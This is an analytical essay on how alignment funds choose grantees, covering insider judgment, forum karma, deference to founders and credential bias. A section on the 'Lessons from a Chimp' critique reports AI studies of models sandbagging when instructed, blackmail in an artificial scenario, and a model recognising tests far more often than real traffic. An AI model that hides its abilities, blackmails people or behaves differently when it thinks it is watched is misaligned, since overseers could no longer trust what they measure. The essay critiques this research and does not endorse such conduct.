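No alignment fund appears to have published separate acceptance rates for applicants its managers already knew and those they didn't. Without those rates, the published record of the April 2019 round, which funded 23 of 100 applicants, is consistent with either equal or very different success rates for the two groups. Suppose the managers had dealt directly with 13 of the 23 recipients, about the same proportion as among Habryka's 14. If they had dealt with 57 of the 100 applicants, both groups would have succeeded about 23% of the time. If they had dealt with only 25, the success rates would have been 52% for applicants they knew and 13% for the rest.

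Even a fund that recorded prior acquaintance and followed every grantee would run into the problem of small numbers. Suppose that 20% of marginal insiders go on to do good work, compared with 35% of marginal outsiders. This would be a large difference and strong evidence that the fund had set a lower bar for insiders. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study would need this many people in each group:

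n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 136.

The first bracket combines the two error rates, the second measures how much the outcomes vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

At its busiest, the Long-Term Future Fund made about 200 grants a year. If a fifth of them were marginal, split equally between insiders and outsiders, the fund would have needed almost seven years at that pace to make 136 marginal grants to each group. It made about 820 grants in total. On the same assumptions, a study of all of them would have had about a 59% chance of detecting the difference. If insiders received 80% of the marginal grants, the chance would fall to about 38%, because so few would have gone to outsiders.

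These calculations assume that reviewers judge work without error. If they rated 10% of good work as bad and 10% of bad work as good, the measured success rates would be 26% and 38%, and a study would need about 234 people in each group. Several funds could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, if they could agree on what counts as good work.

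## Does forum writing let outsiders in or mark who belongs?

The funds' records don't show how many good outsiders they missed. Defenders of insider judgment can argue that nobody has to remain an outsider, since a researcher whom no evaluator has met can write posts until evaluators know her work. In 2019 Oliver Habryka accepted good judgment shown in public forum discussions as an alternative to a recommendation from someone he trusted. How open this route is depends on whose posts get read and what readers reward.

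### How a post becomes evidence

LessWrong estimates that creating an account takes under 30 seconds. An outsider can post without having a university place, paying tuition or being introduced to anyone. An evaluator can then read her argument itself instead of a referee's opinion of it. The post's date shows whether she had an idea before it became fashionable, and the comments show how she responded when somebody found a mistake.

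Anyone can check when a forum post appeared, how readers scored it and who praised it, but a donor who can't follow the argument has to judge it by the score and the praise.

Posts could still do a lot to close the information gap in the earlier worked example, where the judge read outsiders' quality with an error variance of 4 and funded only 7% of those with a true quality of 2. If a body of posts cuts the variance to 1, the reliability of her reading rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the reading an outsider needs to get funded falls from 5 to 2. She then funds half of the outsiders who post and have a true quality of 2. Among all outsiders who post, the share she funds rises from 1.3% to 7.9%.

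### The forums' filters

LessWrong moderators review every new user's first post or comment. According to the site's announcement of its *Rejected Content Section*, they publish what they reject, with an explanation, so an outsider can see what standard they apply. *LW team is adjusting moderation policy* includes a draft of the standard explanation, which says that one common reason for rejection is that the submission doesn't acknowledge or build on responses that are well known on the site.

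Upvotes on LessWrong keep a post near the top of the front page for longer by adding to its karma (the site's points). An ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. Users can also hold down the button to cast a strong vote, which is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, 13 from one with 100,000, and 16 at most, according to jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors. A single strong downvote from someone with 100,000 karma therefore outweighs strong upvotes from twelve new users.

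Users earn karma when others vote for what they write, and karma gives their own votes more weight, so the people whose writing earlier members liked have the most say over what counts as good writing now. One user recalled, in a discussion of LessWrong's *Vote strength* page, that the weighting was partly meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. The Effective Altruism Forum runs on the same software, and its users have argued about the same rule. A critic commenting on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* thought it obviously encouraged groupthink. A defender in the discussion of *Vote power should scale with karma* said that high karma correlates pretty well with good taste. They could imagine the system going wrong if high-karma users came to represent an old orthodoxy, but didn't see this happening.

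LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of. It also has a separate vote for agreement, introduced as an experiment in 2022. *Two factor voting*, a proposal to copy the idea, explains that the separate vote keeps agreement with a claim from being confused with liking the contribution. But the LessWrong FAQ describes the agreement vote as a feature of comments. Posts, which matter more to a funder, have one main score, so upvotes for a post's conclusion and upvotes for its reasoning raise the same number.

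The AI Alignment Forum is much more selective. Its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* puts membership at about 50 to 100 people, though the page still uses Coefficient Giving's old name, so the figure may be out of date. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join, "even if you are doing really great work". People are likely to be invited only after several members are excited about their research. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum, which is one reason the bar is so high. Anyone else can submit a post for review, which may take a few days.

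In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher complained about how the forum chose its members. He and Owen Shen had written a review summarising 70 papers on interpretability. It was posted on the forum under his name, but he couldn't answer comments there because he wasn't a member. He had applied several times, and the moderators refused him after what he called a long and opaque process. The forum's team replied that it basically never invites people unless it has a lot of trust in them and they have a long record of contributions "that we think are good". His case shows that substantial technical work did not always earn that trust. The forum has since made it easier for non-members to submit posts, and it lets them join the discussion of any post of theirs that a member promotes.

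### Who has come in this way?

The Alignment Forum recommends LessWrong as the best place to start for people with no professional or social ties to the field's institutions, and says many such people have contributed there. It doesn't name them or say how many later got grants or jobs. Yudkowsky is probably the best-known alignment writer without a degree, but he founded LessWrong, so he didn't have to win over existing members.

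Some more useful accounts appear in the comments on *Publish or perish* (2023), a post about the opposite problem, alignment researchers who wrote only for the forums. In the post, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, gave a "brief, stylized" version of a few conversations with researchers outside universities and the big AI companies. He had urged them to publish in machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger concluded that funders should make funding conditional on legible outputs.

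Krueger also suspected that avoiding publication created a "moat" around a research topic, since newcomers had to approach the people already working on it and more skilled competitors stayed away. Critics replied that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. They thought the researchers' stated reasons were the real ones. Krueger said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. His account is a stylised memory of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these attitudes were.

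One commenter had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, and found immediate public comments far better than waiting for peer review. Another had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. This commenter was confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if the time had gone into journal papers, and thought that for some projects, getting results into a conference could halve the time left for research. Someone replied that the commenter was unusually proactive and had a PhD, which many newcomers lack. These accounts show that the forum can suit researchers from other fields, but they are little evidence of whether it can replace a credential. People who posted for years without success are also less likely to still be on the forum to describe it.

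The choice between forum and conference has become less stark since 2023. A commenter on Krueger's post later reported "significant movement" towards academic publication over two years. An interpretability researcher at Harvard told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. But the founders of a planned Alignment Journal still think peer review of alignment research is particularly fragmented, with significant gaps between existing venues.

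### What a newcomer pays

Writing for the forums is free, but it takes time. LessWrong's guide for new users says that people there expect others to know concepts such as "Conservation of Expected Evidence" and "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", much as people at a mathematics conference expect others to know calculus. Many of these concepts come from the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. The moderators estimate that the site's core readings total over half a million words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The guide says newcomers don't have to know every idea, but a draft of it said moderators were more likely to approve a first post that showed an understanding of the site's fundamentals.

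Some of this reading is useful preparation. An author who knows the usual objections can save readers time by addressing them, and any field expects newcomers to know its literature. But much of the required vocabulary is about reasoning in general, not how AI systems behave. A physicist may already know the rule of probability behind "Conservation of Expected Evidence" and still sound like an outsider because she uses its textbook name.

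Forum writing is usually unpaid. A person who spends one day a week on posts for two years gives up about 100 working days, which is easier for someone with savings and no children. She must also interest the people who already read the forum. If her topic bores them, her post will get few votes and drop down the front page, and an evaluator who looks it up may assume the low score reflects poor quality.

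An established researcher in another field has even less reason to make this effort, because forum posts count for little in her field. A commenter on Krueger's post had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code or mathematics in the articles to judge them. According to Transformer, Krueger has also written that some of LessWrong's unsubstantiated claims lead established academics to think its users are overconfident and know very little. A physicist who spent two years on the forum could therefore gain standing with alignment funders but lose some with her own colleagues.

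### Do votes predict lasting value?

One advantage of a popular post over a peer-reviewed paper is that many more people have judged it. If twenty readers voted independently and agreed with one another only as much as the PLOS ONE reviewers did, their average would have a reliability of 0.82, compared with 0.32 for two reviewers. But forum readers can see the score and earlier comments before they vote, so their votes aren't independent, and even independent readers could agree on a mistake.

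LessWrong's yearly review comes closest to a test of lasting value. Each year since 2019, users have nominated posts at least a year old that they still think valuable, reviewed them and voted on them again. The delay helps because excitement about a new idea has had time to fade, and readers may have tried to build on it or seen an experiment contradict it.

But the people who vote in the review come from the same community as the first voters, so close agreement between the two votes would show that the community's opinion is stable, but not that it is right. Suppose a post's first score is the sum of its quality, its fit with the community's taste, and luck, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. If the review keeps the quality and taste but draws new luck, the two scores will have a correlation of 2/3. The correlation would also be 2/3 if quality had no effect on either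 score and taste had a variance of 2.

The review is also likely to miss people the filters have already excluded. Users seldom nominate a post that hardly anyone read, and they can't nominate one that moderators kept off the site. Readers who left because they disagreed with the community probably don't come back to vote. A better test would have researchers from outside the community rate a random sample of old posts, including unpopular ones, without seeing the scores or the authors' names. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

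### What a post can show

A good post shows that its author can reason about a problem the field cares about and answer objections. A series of posts over two years also shows that she keeps working without a salary or a supervisor, which is useful to know about someone who wants a grant to work alone.

AI models have weakened both kinds of evidence. In 2026 LessWrong began to require authors to put text a model had written or substantially edited into labelled blocks. Moderators had enforced the previous rule mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently on existing users", and promised to run the same automatic check on both. One commenter called writing something oneself a "proof-of-work" that AI assistance greatly reduces. The new rule still lets authors use arguments they developed with a model's help, provided they write the text themselves, so an evaluator can't assume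 that the author thought of the argument. Asking the author about it in conversation would help, but this favours applicants the evaluator already talks to.

Even a brilliant post is weak evidence of whether its author can carry out a project. Running experiments, hiring people and finishing on budget take other abilities, and a critic of other people's plans may have none of them. A funder who had already paid for a small project by the same person would know more about those abilities.

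A judge also learns nothing from posts about people who never write them. Suppose only one in five outsiders posts, and excellent outsiders are no more likely to post than the rest. The judge in the worked example will fund half of the excellent outsiders who post but still only 7% of those who don't. Overall, she will fund about 15% of excellent outsiders, compared with 93% of equally good insiders. She could ask outsiders who don't post for a sample of their work. If she instead treats not posting as a sign of weak ability, she will fund even fewer of them.

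## Do funders reward agreement with the field's founders?

An evaluator who has read an applicant's posts still has to decide whether they are any good. Yudkowsky thinks a competent alignment researcher notices the lethal difficulties without having to be persuaded of them. But an evaluator can apply that standard only if she already has a view of which difficulties are real. An applicant who comes up with something like Yudkowsky's list will impress her if she thinks the list is mostly right and seem confused if she thinks it is mostly wrong. Critics who say that funders reward agreement with the field's founders can point to this circularity.

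### Who can certify that someone sees the problem?

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's test in *AGI Ruin* would exclude most of his followers, because agreeing with his list of difficulties is not enough to pass. It would also exclude someone who had independently found different difficulties, unless the evaluator could see that those were real too.

Passing such a test is stronger evidence of ability for donors who already trust the person who set it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one applicant in ten has the ability. If Yudkowsky's list is right, half of the able applicants and 5% of the others will come up with it unprompted. If the list is a tempting mistake, 5% of both groups will. If an applicant passes, a donor who is certain that the list is right should put the chance that the applicant has the ability at 53%. A donor who thinks the list is equally likely to be right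 or wrong should put it at 38%, and one who is certain it is wrong should put it at 10%, the same as for an applicant chosen at random.

Independent discovery partly solves this problem. In the example, 9.5% of all applicants will find the list if it is right and 5% if it is wrong, so each person who finds it unprompted nearly doubles the odds that it is right. But such people are now hard to find. According to Transformer, many of the field's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings led them to join it, so they can't show that they would have seen the difficulties without him. Evaluators also can't tell from a post where its ideas came from. They can tell whether an applicant understands the problem as they do, but that test is easier, and a diligent follower can pass it.

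Yudkowsky thought it was a bad sign that nobody else had written such a list. But the absence of other lists also fits a commenter's suggestion, made in the discussion of Paul Christiano's reply, that the list was not especially helpful and other researchers had better things to do.

### Christiano's objections

Christiano (2022), who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees with part of Yudkowsky's complaint. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, that people drift towards whatever is tractable, and that relatively few researchers are working effectively on the problems that matter most. He too would want a funder to look past a list of publications, but he objects to treating Yudkowsky as the judge.

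He argues that Yudkowsky has no special expertise in how research progresses. In his view, Yudkowsky's claims about it don't rest on the history of science, familiarity with working academic disciplines or research experience. He recalls Yudkowsky predicting that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry, and he thinks both predictions count against Yudkowsky. Two predictions are a small sample, but he knew of none more relevant to how scientific disciplines work.

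Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky dismisses research programmes too quickly. Yudkowsky often finds a flaw in one way of carrying out an idea, but the programme needs only one way that works, and future researchers can look for it. Christiano says a critic should at least study the strongest existing version of a programme before concluding that the whole programme will fail, and that Yudkowsky has not done this. He doesn't think Yudkowsky's list properly addresses the most serious hopes for solving alignment, though he allows that it may not have been meant to. If he is right, an evaluator who adopted Yudkowsky's standard would mark applicants down for pursuing ideas that Yudkowsky had never properly examined.

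Two of Christiano's other disagreements with Yudkowsky affect whether anyone needs such a standard. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something from experiments before then. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, for example, and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. An applicant who meets one of those standards has shown some ability, whichever school of thought the evaluator belongs to. Christiano also believes that in almost every field it is much easier to check work than to produce it. He says this about people checking research done by AI systems, but if it also holds for grants, an evaluator could recognise that an applicant had found a difficulty even if she could never have found it herself. Yudkowsky thinks the field can't recognise progress, and if he is right, neither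 experiments nor checking would remove the need for such a standard.

Christiano's way of avoiding this problem is incomplete, even by his own account. He expects the field to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, with little feedback, to answer some of its highest-level questions. Those are probably the questions on which the schools of thought differ most, so evaluators will often have to choose between approaches before any experiment has shown which is better.

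The commenter quoted above, a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment, raised a simpler objection, that no other field requires people to discover its problem for themselves. Nobody tells a climate scientist that she can't contribute because she first heard about global warming from someone else. This slightly misdescribes the test, since Yudkowsky wants people to discover the difficulties of alignment, not just that AI is dangerous. But the comparison still has force, because physicists learn most of the difficulties of physics from textbooks and go on to solve some of them.

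A defender of the test could reply that physicists find out when they are wrong. Another alignment researcher, reviewing Christiano's article for LessWrong's yearly review, recalled Yudkowsky's argument, which the article had not addressed, that if a rocket's designers overlook something important, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to be more fuel-efficient. If alignment is similar, funders have good reason to look for people who notice what everyone else has missed, and mastery of the existing list won't identify them. However, someone still has to judge whether these people's additions to the list are real. The same reviewer sympathised with Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought Christiano's side was often overconfident in the other direction.

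The discussion also contains some evidence that people hide their disagreement. The graduate student shared a private list of objections to Yudkowsky only after Christiano had published his own. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and said that people who disagree should speak up. The student's main reason was the effort of turning notes into a proper post, followed by the fear of looking like a self-impressed newcomer in the middle of a career change. Another commenter thought that LessWrong held people who disagreed with Yudkowsky or other famous users to a much higher standard than those who agreed. Someone else trusted Yudkowsky more because his bluntness suggested that he wasn't trying to protect his status.

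These comments come from a few people in one thread, but the student's second reason would apply to anyone who hopes for a grant from people who read the forum. Evaluators may therefore see more agreement in applicants' writing than the applicants actually feel.

### Which schools of thought get the money?

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* suggests that funders don't reward agreement with Yudkowsky, because its reviewer shares his pessimism but is unhappy with the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). The reviewer had helped alignment projects raise about $2 million and had briefly looked through some five years of Open Philanthropy's grants. They concluded that it relied too much on legible signals and put a lot of emphasis on testing models, on interpretability, and on academics whose work could not possibly scale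 to a strong superintelligence. Their main advice was to fund "actual alignment work" and hire some of the very rare people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merit.

Other critics usually say that money follows membership of the community, while this reviewer found the largest funder too much like an ordinary science foundation. Both could be right about different funders. The reviewer suspected that Schmidt Sciences funded only academics with good credentials, but thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported most of the work that looked really useful. That fund's evaluators have included the president of MIRI, so a pessimist might well like its choices.

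The reviewer disclosed that some of these funders, including ones the review criticised, had supported the reviewer's friends. A more basic problem is that the review depends on the reviewer's opinions about alignment. The reviewer calls some of Manifund's grantmakers bad picks, one of them because he had started a company to automate the economy and had, in the reviewer's opinion, a lot of very bad takes. The reviewer added that "a lot of people who seem to be thinking clearly" shared this opinion, but someone who disagreed with those people would not count them as thinking clearly.

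Manifund replied that it was less "doom-y" than the reviewer and fairly pluralistic, and that it had helped PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. It suggested judging grantmakers by their grants instead of their "vibe". The reviewer had looked at one grantmaker's grants and found them not awful, but not especially good value for such large sums, and wanted to know what had come of a $400,000 grant from two years earlier. Both sides were therefore willing in principle to judge grantmakers by results, although they might disagree about what counts as a good result.

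A history of the field's research directions, posted on LessWrong in 2026, also appears to show the founders' influence declining. It sorts 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, papers and grants, by subject. The "foundations and strategy" category includes agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents, long MIRI's speciality), broad reasoning about global risks, value learning and forecasting. Its share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety rose to about 60%.

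These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The compiler found only nine events for the first period, so 67% is six events. The last period has 82 events, excluding grants and other payments. If the 6% is a share of those 82, it is about five events, and the recorded amount of foundational and strategic activity hardly changed while other recorded activity grew. The compiler also warns that the counts depend on how much information was collected, and that recent years received far more attention. Each event counts once, so founding a tiny research group counts as much as founding a large institute.

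Grants would be better evidence than events, but the history's grant data are thin and point partly the other way. The history lists 79 grants worth about $764 million, including large government programmes, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund alone made more than ten times as many grants. Relative to the number of papers, agent foundations received more money than the average research direction, while interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Funders therefore gave more per paper to agent foundations, one of the founders' subjects, than to interpretability, the fashionable one. But the compiler counted papers by searching for phrases, and "agent foundations" is a recent name for an old subject, so the count probably misses many of its papers. AI companies also pay for much interpretability research themselves.

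The founders' school also shrank partly by its own choice. In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy, so a drop in foundational research after that is weak evidence about whether funders would have paid for more of it.

Neither the review nor the history supports the claim that Yudkowsky's views govern the field's money, and Good Ventures' decision to stop funding MIRI counts against it. But Yudkowsky isn't the only founder. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports complaints that people defer too much to a small group of leaders, and gives Yudkowsky, Christiano and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, as examples. Christiano helped develop a way to train AI models on human preferences that is now standard in commercial systems. According to the researcher who reviewed his article for LessWrong, most people in the AI companies' safety groups lean towards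 his side of the debate. If Christiano counts as a founder, the turn towards experiments may partly reflect his influence replacing Yudkowsky's.

Each funder could also be rewarding its own school of thought, as reviewers in other sciences seem to do. An applicant who fits one school might then do badly at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and well at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or the reverse. She could still get money from the other funder, but the amounts available are very unequal, since Coefficient alone accounts for more than half of the money expected in 2026.

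### Herding around newer views

Dan Hendrycks makes an accusation of this kind when he complains that Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers drove the surge of interest in interpretability. It could be true even if neither group agreed with Yudkowsky about anything. A 2024 paper by the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, describes how the demand for advisers drew some language researchers into interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers can move into a subject for its funding without changing their views.

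Still, the evidence that grantmakers caused the surge is weak. The 2026 history counts 34 interpretability papers in 2020 and 657 in 2025, but few corresponding grants. Some of the people Hendrycks may have had in mind were also cautious about interpretability. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, told McLean that tests of a model's outward behaviour deserved more effort relative to interpretability than they were getting. She thought such tests could provide up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability had "no traction". In December 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own interpretability work, so at least one large employer was willing to move away from a popular subject.

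*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives a more detailed warning about groupthink. It compares research on scheming (an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers lived with their animals, hoped to make history and wrote down the most impressive moments. Herbert Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, documented every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

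Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think scheming research is repeating some of these mistakes. They argue that many claims depend on anecdotes, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, that the theory is weak or unclear, and that researchers exaggerate what they find. In one widely cited experiment, researchers instructed or trained models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that AI systems might hide their abilities from testers, but one would also expect this result from a model that follows instructions. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could see, none of the main studies they cite as evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review.

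They connect these faults to the community that produced the studies, writing that most of the papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community that has argued that artificial general intelligence could arrive soon. They see "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'", but they did not measure this risk, for instance by asking outsiders to interpret the same results and comparing the answers. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models, and they acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper and that the field has high standards for sharing data and code.

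A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. The researcher agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need a proper control, but argued that one striking example can be enough to show that a behaviour is possible. A tester trying to disprove the claim "this model always follows its guidelines", for example, needs only one failure. The researcher also denied that a study in which models resorted to blackmail had buried its artificial set-up in an appendix, because the unrealistic conditions were prominent throughout. The main disagreement was over words like "pretend" and "understand", which the researcher considered best suited to describing deception and the critics considered unwarranted. The researcher replied to the four criticisms of method but did not discuss groupthink.

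Some later work has used the kind of comparison the critics wanted. They had objected that a model that can tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations may not know when it is being tested itself. In May 2026 Anthropic described a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. Using this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real traffic. The comparison makes the result more informative than an anecdote, but it does less to answer the worry about insularity, since Anthropic was examining its own model with its own method.

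None of this shows that funders penalise sceptics. Summerfield and colleagues did not study grants, and they work for an institute that itself funds alignment research. But their paper makes it more plausible that an evaluator who already expects models to scheme could read an ambiguous experiment as a discovery and overrate the applicant who ran it, much as the judge in the earlier worked example mistook agreement for insight. It also matters that an insider, Terrace, ended the excitement about ape language. He had hoped to prove the apes' abilities, but better records changed his mind.

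### How much do insiders disagree?

Conformity among experts in the field is not complete. McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI system takes control of the world, and two explicitly disagreed. Interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six supporters, but two spoke against it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different.

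Many of the experts also criticised the founders. Nine said the field relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical research by saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did much of it, though he too thought experiments had become the best option. Eight called the field too insular. Their reasons included its distance from academia, its dismissal of people who study AI's present harms, its neglect of the social sciences and its jargon. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and that rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things as they did.

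Four interviewees said people in the field don't think for themselves enough. Ole Jorgensen thought many were probably deferring to others without realising it. If so, interviews will tend to understate deference, because these people wouldn't know to report it.

McLean chose his interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so the sample probably exaggerates how much the field disagreed. He also warns that silence on a topic doesn't imply disagreement, so eight out of 17 is a minimum for the number who thought the field insular. Everyone he approached was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could pose an existential risk, so the sample leaves out people who weren't. Much of the criticism was aimed at MIRI, which had no chance to answer it because nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews are also more than two years old, and several questions concern technology that has changed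 a great deal since.

He also selected for seniority. A well-known researcher can publicly call the founders' arguments too theoretical with little risk to her career. The graduate student who kept a list of objections private had more to lose, and people applying for a first grant are usually closer to the student's position.

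## Would relying on credentials be less insular?

A funder who can't tell insight from agreement could judge applicants by their degrees, publications and past grants instead of their opinions. The physicist earned her doctorate without having to agree with Yudkowsky. But universities, journals and grant committees have favourites too, so a funder who relies on their decisions may only replace one group's preferences with another's.

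### Whom each method gets wrong

A funder that relies on credentials will reject capable people who have none, including the forum writer if her posts are as good as the fund's researchers think. It will also fund some people who succeeded elsewhere but have nothing to add to alignment. Insider judges make mistakes about different people, rejecting capable strangers and funding some friends and like-minded applicants who don't deserve it.

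The earlier worked example gives a rough comparison of these errors. If half the applicants are insiders, the insider judge funds about 7.2% of all applicants, and the grantees' average quality is 1.42. Suppose a second judge makes the same number of grants using only credentials, which are equally informative about insiders and outsiders. If credentials correlate with quality at about 0.75, her grantees will be just as good on average. The two judges will also fund about the same number of excellent applicants, but largely different people. Among applicants with a true quality of 2, the insider judge funds 93% of insiders and 7% of outsiders, while the credentials judge funds 52% of each group.

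A correlation of 0.75 would be high for a physics doctorate as a predictor of ability in alignment research. But the example also favors the insider judge by assuming that her readings of insiders have a reliability of 0.8. If the true figure is 0.5 and she knows it, credentials need a correlation of only 0.62 to match her.

Outsiders can spot some mistakes more easily when a funder uses credentials. A rejected applicant knows which requirement she failed, and anyone can count how many grantees come from famous universities. If the funder instead relies on a judgment that outsiders can't check, she can't tell whether the judge saw a real flaw or disliked her vocabulary.

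### Grants that lead to more grants

Credentials reflect the decisions of earlier judges, including the luck and bias in those decisions. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, measured how long such a decision can keep helping a scientist. (The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for success to bring more success.) They studied the main grant programme for young scientists in the Netherlands, which ranks applicants and funds only those above a fixed cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had almost identical scores, so any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant.

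Of the applicants who narrowly won an early grant, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant of €250,000. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). Yet Bol and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in publications or citations, before or after the competition. A funder who treats the first grant as proof of ability would therefore be rewarding luck in these cases.

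Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant (40% did, against 59% of the narrow winners). Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded, so the later committees' decisions seem to have contributed too. The committees may have been impressed by the earlier grant, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

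These results come from one country and apply only to people near the line, and the gap could be much smaller elsewhere. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar pattern in British medical research. Winners brought in more research income afterwards but did no better overall on other academic measures, although women who won gained in citations and influence. In the United States, *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health later outperformed narrow winners, even though they received $290,000 less per person from the agency in the first five years. The weaker scientists among those who missed out may have dropped out of the comparison, so the result doesn't show that rejection improves people.

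In alignment, too, a past grant from an alignment fund looks like a credential that outsiders can verify, but it may rest on only one insider's judgment. If that evaluator favoured a friend, a second funder who trusts the friend's record will favour the friend too, without knowing either of them.

### Does a famous name help?

Researchers have tested for favouritism towards prestigious universities at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that keeps rejected papers and reviewers' scores public. Area chairs make the final decisions after reviewers score each paper. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that, among papers with the same average score, area chairs were more likely to accept those from the ten highest-ranked institutions. Three universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell) accounted for most of the difference. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) also found an advantage for prestigious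 institutions among papers near the acceptance threshold from 2019 to 2025.

Papers with equal scores may still differ in quality, since an area chair may see merits when reading them that the scores miss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, therefore used a database of 5,313 submissions to match borderline papers with similar ones. They found only weak evidence that information about the authors affected decisions. Under an additional assumption, area chairs were harder on papers from high-ranking institutions.

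*Bias at the Borderline* describes a better check, which applies Becker's outcome test only to borderline papers, including rejected ones. If area chairs hold less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' rejected papers should also do better later than other rejected papers. ICLR makes this check possible by leaving rejected papers online. Outsiders couldn't run it on an alignment fund that kept its rejected applications private.

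An experiment at the University of Innsbruck ruled out differences in paper quality by using a single paper. According to *Pandora's Box*, the experimenters invited 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua and some neither. Of the researchers who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's and 30.7% of those who saw no name. The experimenters then randomly gave those who had agreed without seeing a name one of three versions of the paper, which named Smith, Inoua or neither. The version with Smith's name got the highest marks.

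A Nobel prize is an extreme case, and lesser prestige may matter less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports weak evidence of such bias in how researchers judge abstracts. A funder who relied on credentials would probably favour famous people and places somewhat, but the evidence doesn't show that this would be worse than favouring friends.

### Who could have started the field?

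Universities once offered few ways to earn credentials in alignment. In the comments on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Wentworth (2023) recalled that the field's early funders noticed the alignment problem when concern about it "wasn't already mainstream". A funder who had waited for university departments to certify alignment researchers would have had almost nobody to choose from, and would have turned away Yudkowsky, who has no degree.

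It is less clear how hostile universities were. A commenter replied to Wentworth that many alignment researchers had done a significant part of their work in academia or with some public support. If so, a funder who accepted a doctorate in any related subject would have missed only part of the early field. The argument has also weakened because computer science departments have taken up AI safety, so a young researcher can now earn ordinary credentials by working on alignment. It still applies to any approach that departments don't yet recognise.

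### What acquaintances know

Defenders of insider judgment also point out that credentials such as a list of publications won't show whether an applicant invented data, mistreated colleagues or took an earlier grant and produced nothing. Someone who worked with the applicant may know, and a judge who knows that person can find out with one message, whereas vetting a stranger takes hours.

Linch Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, described cases from his work for the Long-Term Future Fund. He changed some details and merged some cases to protect the applicants. Adverse selection here means that a new funder sees an unusually large share of bad projects, because experienced funders have already funded many of the good ones and turned down the rest.

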